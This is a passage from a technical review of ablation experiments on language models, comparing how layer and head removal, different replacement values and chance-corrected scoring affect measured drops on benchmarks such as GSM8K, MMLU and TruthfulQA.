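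Pruned models sometimes degenerate into repetitive text, but this does not explain every drop in their scores. Shrestha and colleagues measured how often four-token sequences recurred and how similar a model's responses were to one another. Removing layer 2 of Qwen raised repetition and lowered scores. At several other layers of Qwen and Llama, removal sharply lowered mathematics and programming scores, but the text remained mostly normal. Without layer 24, Mistral often rambled after giving a valid answer, which raised repetition but did not lower its scores.

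Repetition therefore can't account for all of the loss in these models. It may matter more in models that write longer reasoning. After Wang and colleagues removed one layer from s1.1-7B, which writes thousands of tokens of reasoning, the model reached the correct prime number, 17, in an AIME24 problem, then wrote "17 divides 83521-17" again and again. On another problem, it found a valid candidate and then kept rechecking the same cases. Changing how the software picked tokens, including by penalizing repetition, did not fix this.

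A comparison task of the same form would strengthen the evidence for a lost skill. If removing Llama's middle layers also ruined its performance on equally hard, non-arithmetic questions with one-token answers, the damage would not be limited to arithmetic.

### The damage enters again with every token

In tasks where software scores fixed answer options, the model reads text that a person wrote. The ablation distorts how the model processes that text but leaves the text unchanged. In tasks where the model writes an answer, the ablated network runs again for every token and reads what it has already written, so a wrong number in the third line becomes part of the input for the fourth.

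Earlier mistakes can make later steps less accurate, so the error rate per step may not stay constant. Sinha and colleagues tested for this effect in intact models. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked the model to keep a running sum. The plan and the facts were in the prompt, so the model only had to look up a number and add it. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

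To test whether the model's own errors contributed to the drop in accuracy, researchers rewrote the conversation history with different proportions of wrong sums. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone had some effect. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. Larger models were no less susceptible to these errors, but models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected.

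The decline also depends on how hard each step is. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes models that reliably keep a written counter when they only have to add 1 each time. An ablation that makes an easy step difficult could therefore plausibly cause a decline that the intact model avoids, although Sinha and colleagues did not run any ablations.

The evidence for ablated models comes from the length of their outputs. Jing and colleagues' pruned model used 15.5% more reasoning tokens on MATH-500, 24.8% more on AIME and more than twice as many on GSM8K, where the average rose from 386 to 799. Almost all the GSM8K solutions still finished, and accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, so the extra length alone did little harm.

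On AIME, the share of solutions cut off at the 32,768-token limit rose by 13.1 points after the ablation, to 21.4%, while accuracy fell by 14.0 points. The cutoffs may explain much of the drop, since the two changes are similar in size, but some of the unfinished solutions would have been wrong anyway. The cutoffs also complicate the compounding calculation above, because a solution can reach the limit without containing a wrong step.

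Jing and colleagues then sorted the MATH-500 problems by how much reasoning they had needed before pruning. Accuracy fell by 10.5 points on the 20% that had needed the most reasoning and by 3.2 points on the next 30%, but did not fall on the remaining half. In the top 20%, the share of solutions that were cut off also rose by 11.0 points. These problems were also the hardest. Before pruning, the model solved 71.0% of them, compared with about 98% of the others, so difficulty could produce the same pattern.

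Letting an ablated model reason for longer doesn't necessarily help. Wang and colleagues limited models' reasoning to between 512 and 8,192 tokens. The intact Qwen3-8B improved as the limit rose. With two or three layers removed, it scored much lower and soon stopped improving. Retraining on 10,000 reasoning examples raised the ablated model's scores, but the gap between it and the intact model still widened with longer reasoning.

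The way researchers choose which components to ablate can add to the difference between reading and writing, because a neuron that seems inactive while the model reads a question may be important when it writes the answer. Jing and colleagues cite results from ReCal, a pruning method that Jiang and colleagues published in 2026. Pruning neurons chosen by their activity while Qwen3-8B read prompts cut its AIME score from 61.4% to 2.2%. When the choice was based on the model's own responses, with extra weight on the places where pruning did the most damage, the pruned model scored 25.7%.

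### Some tasks may have more routes to an answer

An ablation may hurt a task less if another component can do the same job as the one removed. The same ablation could therefore affect two tasks differently even if they have the same length, difficulty and scoring rule. Other components can also change their contributions after an ablation, which researchers call self-repair.

*How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found several routes to the answer in a reasoning task. It studied how Llama-2 7B answers questions about invented creatures, such as whether Max is bright, given that Max is a lempus, lempuses are tumpuses and tumpuses are bright. The model writes out the chain of reasoning before answering. Several attention heads in the second half of the network write the answer token into the residual stream at the same time. They obtain it from the question, from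 the worked examples in the prompt and from the reasoning the model has just written. Which source matters most varies from step to step. The study did not compare this task with classification, so it can't show which kind of task has more routes.

Song and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B science questions with and without relevant evidence in the prompt, removing one layer at a time. With the evidence, accuracy was higher and removing a layer reduced it less, especially for middle and deep layers. The evidence may have given the model a second way to find the answer. It may equally have increased the correct option's lead over the others, so that more damage was needed to change the answer under option scoring.

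Ablations of single heads in two models suggest that the model matters as much as the task. In layer 35 of Qwen3-8B, removing any one of a few heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 60 points, while removing most of the others made little difference. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, removing any single head in the three layers tested lowered it by at most about 3 points. Layer 35 of Qwen was chosen because removing it did so much damage, so the comparison exaggerates the contrast. Still, the size of a drop on GSM8K depends on how the particular network learned to solve such problems.

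### Which explanations have separate tests

MMLU and GSM8K differ in their scoring rule, required skills, difficulty and the amount of text the model writes, so comparing them can't show which of these differences explains why an ablation hurts one more than the other. Song and colleagues' comparison on MMLU keeps the questions the same, but asking for a written answer still changes both the scoring and the number of tokens the ablated model must produce.

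In ablated models, the clearest separate test is for the loss of a skill, because the one-token arithmetic problems leave no room for errors to build up. Felicio's experiment isolates the effect of margins on single tokens. Sinha and colleagues isolated the effect of a model's own mistakes, but only in intact models. To test that effect after an ablation, researchers could have the damaged model continue a solution that the intact model began, then compare the result with its performance when it continues its own. It would also help to apply the ablation only while the model reads the question, or only while it writes.

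The effect of compounding errors is hard to separate from the effect of difficulty in these benchmarks, because longer problems are usually harder too. The running sum would allow a cleaner experiment, since each additional word makes the task longer without changing the operation at each step. The number of available routes is harder to control, and none of these studies compares it between classification and reasoning.

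## How much does the result depend on what replaces the removed output?

Most of the score drops described so far come from zero ablation. Skipping a layer, for example, has the same effect as replacing its output with zeros. The rest of the network still processes whatever value replaces the missing output. A different replacement value can make the drop several times smaller, and can even change the sign of a measured effect.

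### Six replacement values

Let A(x) be a component's output on input x. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes an ablation as running the model on x with that output set to some value a. Ablation methods differ in how they set a. Several use reference inputs, written x′, which the researcher picks, often from the task under study.

| Method | Replacement value | What it leaves in place |
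|---|---|---|
| Zero | a = 0 | Nothing from the component |
| Mean | a = average of A(x′) over the reference inputs | Whatever is the same for all reference inputs |
| Resample | a = A(x′) for a randomly drawn x′ | The same, plus details that belong to another input |
| Counterfactual | a = A(π(x)), where π(x) is an input matched to x | Everything that x and its matched input share |
| Optimal | a = a*, the constant with the lowest average loss | A constant fitted to the task |
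| Gaussian noise | a = A(x) + Z, where Z is random with mean zero | A blurred version of the original output |

Counterfactual ablation can preserve much of the information in the original output. For example, a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". If the matched input is the same sentence with other names, the replacement still carries information about the grammar, the store and the apple, and only the names are wrong. Researchers have to design these pairs by hand for each task, and Li and Janson point out that some tasks may not have suitable pairs. A GSM8K problem could be paired with the same problem using different numbers, but the two written solutions would soon stop lining up.

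Researchers usually add Gaussian noise to the vectors that represent the input words. Li and Janson did this with GPT-2-XL, an older language model, on prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The intact model gave the correct answer an average probability of 30.6%. Adding noise with three times the usual standard deviation to the vectors for the subject (here, the Eiffel Tower) lowered this to 12.3%. Replacing those vectors with the same constant for every subject lowered it to 8.7%. The noisy prompts therefore probably still carried some information about the subject.

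### A worked example

Suppose an attention head writes 12 for inputs of class A and 8 for inputs of class B, and the two classes are equally common. Its output is 10 plus or minus 2, and only the sign carries the class. The next stage subtracts 10, which leaves a signal s of +2 or −2, and converts the signal into a probability:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The intact model gives the right class a probability of 88%. The table shows the effect of each ablation. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the right class.

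| Replacement | Signal s | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | +2 for A, −2 for B | 100% | 0.13 |
| Mean (10) | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Zero | −10 | 50% | 5.00 |
| Resample (8 or 12 at random) | +2 or −2 at random | 50% | 1.13 |
| Counterfactual (matched input from the other class) | −2 for A, +2 for B | 0% | 2.13 |
| Optimal (also 10) | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 2 | Right sign 84% of the time | 84% | 0.36 |

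Mean ablation removes the information about the class, so the model can only guess. Zero ablation removes it too, but sends the next stage a signal of −10, five times the magnitude of any it normally receives. The model then answers B with near certainty for every input.

Accuracy hides this difference because always answering B is right half the time, but the loss is about seven times higher under zero ablation. Zero ablation would look almost harmless on a test of mostly B questions, but it would reduce accuracy to 0% on a test of only A questions.

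Zero and mean ablation differ here because the head's average output is far from zero compared with its variation. If the head's outputs were +2 and −2, averaging 0, the two methods would be identical.

### Which inputs go into the average

Mean ablation removes only what varies across the reference inputs. If a researcher averaged the head's output over class A inputs alone, the result would be 12, and the ablated model would always answer A. The ablation would therefore change nothing on class A questions.

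Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show how the choice of replacement affects the search for circuits. They used a tiny transformer whose weights came from a compiler instead of training, so they knew exactly what program it ran. At each position in a string, it outputs the share of characters so far that are an "x". One connection only passes on the position of each character. This information is the same for every string, so resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy and does no damage, while zero ablation destroys it.

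Whether the connection belongs to the circuit therefore depends on the replacement value. Earlier researchers counted it as part of the correct circuit but tested three circuit-finding algorithms that used or approximated resample ablation, so the algorithms seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit as the connections that resample ablation shows to be necessary, and had all three algorithms work on connections. Each algorithm then found the circuit perfectly.

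The same choice arises in trained models. Every prompt modeled on the sentence about Mary and John calls for a name. Mean ablation over these prompts can preserve whatever makes the model produce a name, so that it tests only how the model picks the right one. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the parts that make the model produce a name.

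On a benchmark such as GSM8K, replacing a component's output with its average over the benchmark's problems would preserve whatever the component contributes to all of them, perhaps including a tendency to work in steps, while an average over ordinary text might not. Two researchers could therefore both report mean ablation of the same layer on the same benchmark and have removed different things.

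Li and Janson computed a separate average for each position in their prompts, which are short and follow fixed templates. Only the longest prompts reach the last positions. If just one prompt reaches a position, the average is that prompt's own output, so substituting it removes nothing. To avoid this, they pooled the later positions. Averaging by position would make less sense for written solutions to word problems, because they vary far more in length and the tenth word of one solution has little in common with the tenth word of another.

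The number of reference inputs also affects the result. In one of Miller and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, a circuit's score rose steadily as they averaged over more reference prompts.

### Deleting information and inserting misleading information

According to Li and Janson, an ablation can harm a model by deleting information about the input that later components need, or by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. The inserted value may make the model treat the input as a different one, as resample ablation does in the worked example whenever the head writes 8 for an input of class A. The value may also conflict with information from the remaining components in a way that never occurred in training, and later components may respond incoherently.

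The difference can be large even when the inserted value is an ordinary one. Li and Janson describe a model that uses one component to distinguish two inputs with complete certainty. Without the component's information, a reasonable prediction would give each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the component's output is instead replaced with its value for the other input, the model gives the right label a probability of zero, and the loss is infinite.

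Researchers usually want to know how much the model loses through deletion alone. Optimal ablation is Li and Janson's attempt to measure this. Write M(x) for the intact model's output, M(x, a) for its output with the component fixed at a, and L for a measure of how far apart two outputs are. The average damage from a constant a is

g(a) = average over inputs x of L(M(x, a), M(x))

Optimal ablation uses the constant a* that minimizes g. The intact model's distance from its own output is zero, so g(a) is also the loss gap, which is the ablated model's loss minus the intact model's.

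Li and Janson prove that no method whose replacement value doesn't depend on the input can have a smaller gap. Such a method may always insert the same value, as zero and mean ablation do, or draw one at random, as resample ablation does. Because the draw is independent of the current input, the expected damage when it produces a value a is g(a). The method's overall damage is therefore an average of values of g, which can't be lower than the smallest value, g(a*).

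The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation or noise, because their replacement values depend on the input. In the worked example, noise gives a loss of 0.36, compared with 0.69 for optimal ablation, because the noisy value still contains some information about the class.

A constant that keeps the model's probabilities close to the original on average also doesn't guarantee the highest accuracy, because it can still change which answer ranks first. Li and Janson searched for the constant by starting from the mean and adjusting it with gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure also used to train networks. This search may not reach the best value.

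If the model's output depends linearly on the component and L is the squared distance, the best constant is the mean, so no search is needed and mean ablation is the same as optimal ablation. Real networks are far from linear, so their best constant can be very different from the mean.

Neither zero nor the optimal constant contains information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute all the extra damage from zero ablation to misleading information. This assumes that the constant part of a component's output isn't part of its function. If a layer adds the same vector to every input and later layers rely on it, removing the layer also removes that vector. The resulting damage matters to an engineer who wants to delete the layer, but it distorts the result for a researcher who wants to know what the layer computes about each input.

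### How far the methods disagree

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. They ablated each component separately and measured the loss gap in KL divergence, which is how much two sets of probabilities differ. The rank correlation in the table shows how closely each method's ordering of the components matches the order under counterfactual ablation, with 1 meaning the same order.

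| Method | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, replacing the output with a better constant would eliminate about 89% of the damage from zero ablation and 67% of the damage from mean ablation. Counterfactual and optimal ablation do similar damage for most components, but the average damage is more than eight times as large under counterfactual ablation, so it must do far more damage than optimal ablation for a few components.

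The replacement value also affects how closely a circuit appears to match the intact model. Li and Janson searched for circuits of a given size that matched the intact model as closely as possible when everything outside the circuit was ablated. At 1,000 connections, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss gap 62% lower than the best under mean ablation and 88% lower than the best under resample ablation.

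They also tested a circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand for this task. Under the other methods, the search found circuits with fewer connections and a loss gap 84% to 85% lower, which suggests that the hand-made circuit is poor. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss gap only 29% lower than the hand-made one.

Miller and colleagues scored the hand-made circuit differently, measuring how strongly the model preferred the right name to the wrong one as a percentage of the intact model's preference. The circuit's discoverers had reported 87%, using mean ablation. Resample ablation gave lower scores. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components gave much higher ones, with a median well over 100% when the circuit was limited to particular word positions. None of these changes affects the circuit, but a score well over 100% or well below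 87% might have led its discoverers to include other components.

Another of their tests clearly shows how a replacement can add misleading information. Pythia-2.8B had to name the sport of a famous basketball, baseball or football player. When they applied mean ablation to the whole model, its accuracy was about 33%, as expected from guessing among three sports. With resample ablation, accuracy was 0%, because the replacement always came from a player of a different sport. Both ablations removed all information about the player in the question, but resample ablation also supplied a wrong answer.

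In an informal experiment on the language model Gemma-2-2B, described in a forum post, zero ablation and mean ablation of the same attention head had opposite effects on a feature inside the network. The author trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the residual stream down into many features. One feature became active when a word or phrase occurred for the second time. Zero-ablating an attention head in the same layer reduced the feature's activity by 57%, which suggested that the head was its main source, but mean-ablating the head increased the activity by 7%. Anyone who had tried only zero ablation would have reported a connection that mean ablation doesn't support. The result comes from one layer of one model, and it concerns a feature's activity, not a task score.

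By contrast, when Morcos and colleagues ablated the units of their convolutional CIFAR-10 networks one after another, zeros did significantly less damage than the units' averages, which they computed separately for each location in the image. They therefore used zero in the rest of their experiments, but they don't explain the difference.

One possible explanation is that these networks apply a function to each unit that turns negative values into zero. Suppose a unit outputs 0 on 90% of images and 10 on the rest, so its mean is 1. Replacing its output with 0 changes nothing on 90% of the images, while replacing it with the mean adds a weak false signal to each of them. With many units ablated, these false signals could add up. An attention head's output doesn't tend to be exactly zero in this way.

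Training can also make zero a suitable replacement value. Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero during training, so the network learns to work without them. Li and Janson note that zero ablation measures deletion accurately in networks trained this way. However, dropout also encourages a network to spread the same computation over several components, so each one looks less important than it would without dropout.

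### Values that the network never produces

Researchers often object to zero ablation because it gives later components off-distribution values, which the network doesn't produce on ordinary inputs. Mean ablation can have the same problem. In the worked example, the head only writes 8 or 12, so the next stage has never received the mean, 10.

Values that the network produces separately may never occur together. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a circle in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose the pairs of values that two neurons produce fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. If a researcher takes the first neuron's value from one input and the second neuron's value from the other, as in resample ablation of a single neuron, the result is (1, 1), which is about 1.41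 from the origin and so outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues prove that making every possible swap will produce such combinations for nearly every shape, except a box aligned with the axes.

It is therefore unrealistic to avoid off-distribution values altogether. Li and Janson similarly argue that the neurons in a layer are so closely related that changing almost any of them alone creates a combination the network would never produce. It matters more whether the unusual values affect the computation that follows.

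Some have no effect. If the next stage multiplies its input h by a matrix W, adding a vector v changes nothing as long as Wv = 0:

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

If the next stage reads only the sum of two neurons, raising one by 3 and lowering the other by 3 doesn't change the network's output, however unusual the new values are. Grant and colleagues call such divergence from the usual values harmless for claims about the network's overall behaviour. It could still mislead a researcher studying the two neurons separately.

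Divergence does harm when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that adds up the outputs of three units and answers A if the total is above zero and B otherwise. The third unit computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network receives two inputs of class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and two of class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit outputs 0 on all four. A researcher subtracts the average of the B inputs from the average of the A inputs and adds the difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first B input, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit now outputs 0.5, the other two output 0, and the network answers A.

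The result came entirely from a unit that never helps recognise natural examples of class A. But the researcher was hoping for this result, and would probably conclude that the difference vector captures how the network recognises class A.

A change of this kind can affect a network's output in some contexts but not others. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a value that represents context. After the same intervention, the network still outputs A when the context value is below 0.75, but switches to C when it is higher. Similarly, an ablation could lower scores on one benchmark but not another because only the first includes contexts in which the unusual values matter.

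Grant and colleagues also found divergence in trained models when they changed internal values with several methods, but they didn't measure it for zero or mean ablation. They had no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built test cases with known answers by adding hidden pathways to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt unless an intervention pushes the network outside its usual range. Liu and Chen then intervened to make the models switch a verb between singular and plural, or a pronoun between "he" and "she". If the changed answer disappeared when they turned off the added pathways, the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism.

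Measuring how far the inserted values lie from ordinary ones failed to detect such cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task. Scores below 0.5 mean that the inserted values tended to be closer to ordinary ones when the intervention worked through a hidden pathway than when it was genuine.

Liu and Chen had more success looking at the effects in later layers. They repeated each intervention while holding every later neuron within its ordinary range for that answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for the answer disappeared. This detector scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway drove individual neurons out of range. It scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of their values was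 unusual.

In the original models, which had no added pathways, the detector flagged at most 0.8% of successful interventions of the standard types. This is reassuring only about unusual activity in individual neurons, because in the models with added pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of cases with such activity but at most 2.6% of cases with unusual combinations of activity across neurons.

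Optimal ablation uses training to find a constant that replaces a component's output. That constant might reduce the loss partly through a pathway that the intact model never uses, which would make the component look less important than it is. A result from Liu and Chen suggests this risk, although they didn't test ablation. When they trained an intervention to produce the desired answer, it often used the hidden pathways. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on added pathways of the easily detected kind. Li and Janson reduce the risk somewhat by restricting a head's constant to values that the head could write into the residual stream.

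### Conclusions that survive a change of method

The choice of replacement changes the measured size of an effect more than it changes the ranking of components by importance. In Li and Janson's comparison, the rankings under mean, resample and optimal ablation each have a rank correlation of at least 0.825 with the ranking under counterfactual ablation. For zero ablation, the correlation is only 0.590.

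Individual findings can also hold up when the replacement changes. In the Gemma experiment, ablating another head reduced the activity of another feature by about 30% under both zero and mean ablation. The findings of a study on whether circuits are specific to one task also held under mean ablation. This agreement is useful because zero and mean ablation insert different values, so a result that depended on one value would probably not appear with the other.

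Li and Janson's proof shows that the optimal gap can't be larger than the gap under zero, mean or resample ablation. So if setting a component to zero barely changes the model's output on a task, the optimal gap must be small, and the task requires little of the information that the component carries about each input, at least while the other components are intact. If the optimal gap is large, the other three gaps must be large too, but a large gap under zero ablation alone doesn't show whether the optimal gap is large.

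This last case includes the large drops on GSM8K after layer removal, although the proof doesn't strictly apply to drops in accuracy. The comparisons of replacement values described here used image classification, repeated words or predictions of a single word, so they can't show how much of a collapse in written reasoning comes from the zeros. Researchers could test this by replacing each removed layer's output with its average or a trained constant, then measuring GSM8K and MMLU again. Li and Janson mention pruning methods that already replace a removed block with a trained constant. If GSM8K accuracy stayed near zero with such a constant while MMLU accuracy held up, it would be much harder to attribute the gap between the two tasks to the use of zeros as replacements.

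## How can drops on different tasks be compared?

A 20-point drop can mean very different things on two benchmarks, because the intact model starts from different scores and guessing earns different amounts. Researchers state drops in three main ways. Write b for the baseline, a for the ablated model's score and c for the chance level:

points lost = b − a

share retained = a / b

share retained above chance = (a − c) / (b − c)

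The last formula divides the ablated model's margin over guessing by the intact model's margin. On GSM8K, where c is about 0, it gives about the same result as a / b. If researchers compare several ablations of one model on one task, b and c stay fixed, so all three formulas rank the ablations the same way. The rankings can differ when researchers compare drops between tasks.

### One experiment on three scales

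Borobia and colleagues removed either the 18 linear-attention layers or the 6 standard attention layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B. They tested it on 2,000 questions each from MMLU and HellaSwag, 299 from ARC-Challenge and 100 from GSM8K. The table applies the three formulas to their scores, in per cent.

| Removed layers | Task | Baseline | Ablated score | Points lost | Retained | Retained above chance |
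|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | MMLU | 48.9 | 25.0 | 23.9 | 51 | 0 |
| Linear attention | GSM8K | 35.0 | 0.0 | 35.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear attention | ARC-Challenge | 74.2 | 26.1 | 48.1 | 35 | 2 |
| Linear attention | HellaSwag | 51.6 | 26.8 | 24.8 | 52 | 7 |
| Standard attention | MMLU | 48.9 | 21.4 | 27.5 | 44 | −15 |
| Standard attention | GSM8K | 35.0 | 0.0 | 35.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard attention | ARC-Challenge | 74.2 | 22.7 | 51.5 | 31 | −5 |
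| Standard attention | HellaSwag | 51.6 | 34.1 | 17.5 | 66 | 34 |

Without its linear-attention layers, the model scores no better than chance on either MMLU or GSM8K. It retains 51% of its MMLU score and none of its GSM8K score, but the 51% is what chance alone would give, so it doesn't show that half of the model's knowledge survived while its mathematics disappeared. Ranking the tasks by points lost gives yet another order, with ARC-Challenge worst hit, mainly because the intact model scored highest there.

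The table shows clear surviving ability only on HellaSwag without standard attention, where the model keeps about 34% of its margin over guessing. Allowing for sampling error on 2,000 questions, the true figure is between about 26% and 42%.

A score of 21.4% on MMLU is further below 25% than chance variation on 2,000 questions would normally produce. The damaged model may favour one letter whatever the question, in which case its score is the share of questions with that letter as the answer. When comparing lost ability, it is reasonable to treat the negative values as zero.

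The GSM8K scores of zero are also imprecise. A model that solves 3% of such problems has about a 5% chance of getting none right in a sample of 100, so the ablated model could have kept up to roughly 9% of its baseline accuracy.

Each layer includes an MLP block, so removing the 18 linear-attention layers also removes three quarters of the model's MLP blocks. The scores can't be used to separate the effect of losing linear attention from the effect of losing those MLP blocks.

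### What the correction for guessing assumes

Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest. Its score is s = k + (1 − k)c, which gives

k = (s − c) / (1 − c)

*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a paper on training data, uses this formula to put scores from benchmarks with different numbers of answer options on one scale. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* describes a similar adjustment for the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. For Qwen3.5-0.8B's MMLU baseline of 48.9%, k is about 32%.

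An older version comes from the theory of school and psychological tests. *STEER-ME* (2025), a benchmark of economic reasoning, gives one point for each right answer and subtracts 1/(K − 1) for each wrong one, where K is the number of options. The average per question is then

s − (1 − s)/(K − 1) = (s − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

This is the same formula with c = 1/K. Dividing the ablated model's k by the intact model's k cancels 1 − c and leaves (a − c) / (b − c). If the model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, the share retained above chance is therefore the share of the answers it knew that it still knows after the ablation.

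Models often have partial knowledge instead. A model that can always rule out two of the four options, and then guesses between the other two, scores 50% on average. Under the formula, that score corresponds to knowing a third of the answers, although the model may not be certain of any. An ablation that removes the ability to rule out options would therefore lower the score by the same amount as one that erases knowledge of a third of the answers.

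The number of options can also vary within a benchmark. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which describes the language model Gopher, covers 62 multiple-choice tasks with between 2 and 34 options and subtracts the chance level for each question. The correction left the broad pattern of results unchanged, but the corrected scores tracked model size more closely. *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on the arts, applies the full formula to each question and then averages, which can give a different result from correcting the overall score. If a benchmark has equal numbers of two-option and six-option questions and a model gets half of each kind right, the average of the corrected scores is 20%, while correcting the overall score with the average chance level gives 25%.

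### A low baseline can look like robustness

Borobia and colleagues describe TruthfulQA as the task most robust to ablation. Qwen's score fell 5.5 points without linear attention, from 28.5% to 23.0%, and 1.8 points without standard attention, to 26.7%. It kept 81% and 94% of its original score, a far larger share than on any other task in the experiment.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA*, which people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. For some of the questions, they tried drafts on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. In their multiple-choice tests, most models scored below chance and none scored significantly above it. A small language model without further training in truthfulness should therefore have a low score before ablation.

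Borobia and colleagues don't specify which multiple-choice version they used. In MC1, each correct answer comes with four or five wrong ones, according to *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), a follow-up by the benchmark's creators. Guessing among five or six options scores 17% to 20% on average, and questions with fewer options can raise the overall average to about 22%. If Borobia and colleagues used MC1, Qwen started only 6.5 to 11.5 points above chance, so a drop of 5.5 points removes a large part of that margin.

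When the margin over chance is this small, the corrected figure depends heavily on the exact chance level. Without linear attention, Qwen keeps 52% of its margin if chance is 17%, but only 15% if chance is 22%. The same scores could therefore be read as moderate robustness or near-total loss.

The other hybrid model, Falcon-H1-0.5B, shows the problem more clearly. Each of its 36 blocks runs attention in parallel with a state space model (SSM), a component that processes text in order and keeps a fixed-size running summary of it. The intact Falcon scored 22.3% on TruthfulQA, close to chance, and no ablation lowered that score. Removing every SSM raised it to 26.3%, even though the same ablation reduced the model's ARC-Challenge score from 73.6% to 21.1%.

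Borobia and colleagues suggest that the damage may reduce the model's confidence in misleading answers. That would fit how Lin and colleagues designed the questions. A model that tends to choose popular falsehoods can score below chance, in which case damage that makes its choices more random will raise its score. Sampling error could also account for much of the rise, which was only 4 points on 790 questions.

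### Partial removals leave something to compare

Chance correction can also confirm that an ablation harmed one task more than another. Borobia and colleagues removed one kind of component from the early, middle or late third of Falcon's blocks, which often left scores well above chance. The table shows the percentage of the above-chance score that remained.

| Components removed from Falcon | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
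|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early SSM | 2 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Middle SSM | 64 | 70 | 79 | 70 |
| Late SSM | 91 | 88 | 90 | 40 |
| Early attention | 9 | −1 | 73 | 10 |
| Middle attention | 60 | 63 | 62 | 0 |
| Late attention | 95 | 84 | 92 | 65 |

Without attention in the middle third, Falcon kept about 60% of its margin on all three classification tasks but solved no GSM8K problems. Neither the chance level nor the small sample can explain this gap. Borobia and colleagues used only 50 GSM8K problems here, so a model with a true score of 6% would have a reasonable chance of solving none, but even that score would be only 15% of the baseline.

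When the middle SSM components were removed, however, GSM8K retained 70%, about as much as the classification tasks. The size of the difference between tasks therefore depends on which components are removed. Removing all of them at once hides this because nearly every score falls close to chance.

Equal figures in this table don't imply equal damage inside the network, because errors compound over the steps of a GSM8K solution. The correction removes only the points a model can get by guessing, so all other differences between the tasks remain.

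### Differences below the floor

In Qwen, removing all the linear-attention layers gave a mean accuracy of 20.2% over the five benchmarks. Removing 18 random layers gave 19.9%, averaged over three draws. Guessing would give about 19% on average over these benchmarks, so both models scored near chance. Their similar scores therefore don't show that accuracy depends only on how many layers are removed, since one model could be much more damaged than the other and still score the same.

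Perplexity does distinguish between ablations that leave accuracy near chance. It comes from the model's average loss on the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = e^(average loss)

The intact Qwen had a perplexity of 7.6 on a collection of Wikipedia articles, meaning it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 7.6 tokens. Removing the standard attention layers raised the perplexity to 625, or 82 times the baseline. Removing the linear-attention layers raised it to 268,337, or about 35,200 times the baseline. Mean accuracy in the two cases was 21.0% and 20.2%.

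The comparison also depends on the choice of scale. The increases in loss are 4.41 and 10.47, so the second is about 2.4 times as large as the first. In perplexity, the same two increases differ by a factor of about 430. Both scales are valid, but a ratio of perplexities makes any large difference in loss look enormous.

Perplexity also has a chance level. According to Qwen's description of the model, its vocabulary contains 248,320 tokens, so a model that gave each token the same probability would have a perplexity of 248,320. Without its linear-attention layers, Qwen does slightly worse than this. Removing 18 random layers gave an average perplexity of about 1.75 million. Perplexity can rise above chance because a model can give the correct tokens less probability than a uniform guess would. Since neither ablated model predicts text better than uniform guessing, a comparison between them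 mostly reflects how heavily their predictions are concentrated on wrong tokens.

Averages of perplexity can also mislead. Removing six random layers from Qwen gave a mean perplexity of 41,154 over five trials, 66 times the 625 from removing the six standard attention layers. Nearly all of that mean came from one trial, in which the six layers included the first. The other four trials averaged about 350, lower than the 625 for the attention layers. Averaging the losses of all five trials before converting to perplexity would give at most about 1,250, only twice the value for the attention layers. The factor of 66 mostly reflects the importance of the first layer, which uses linear attention and so is not removed with the standard attention layers.

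### Why lower perplexity need not mean higher accuracy

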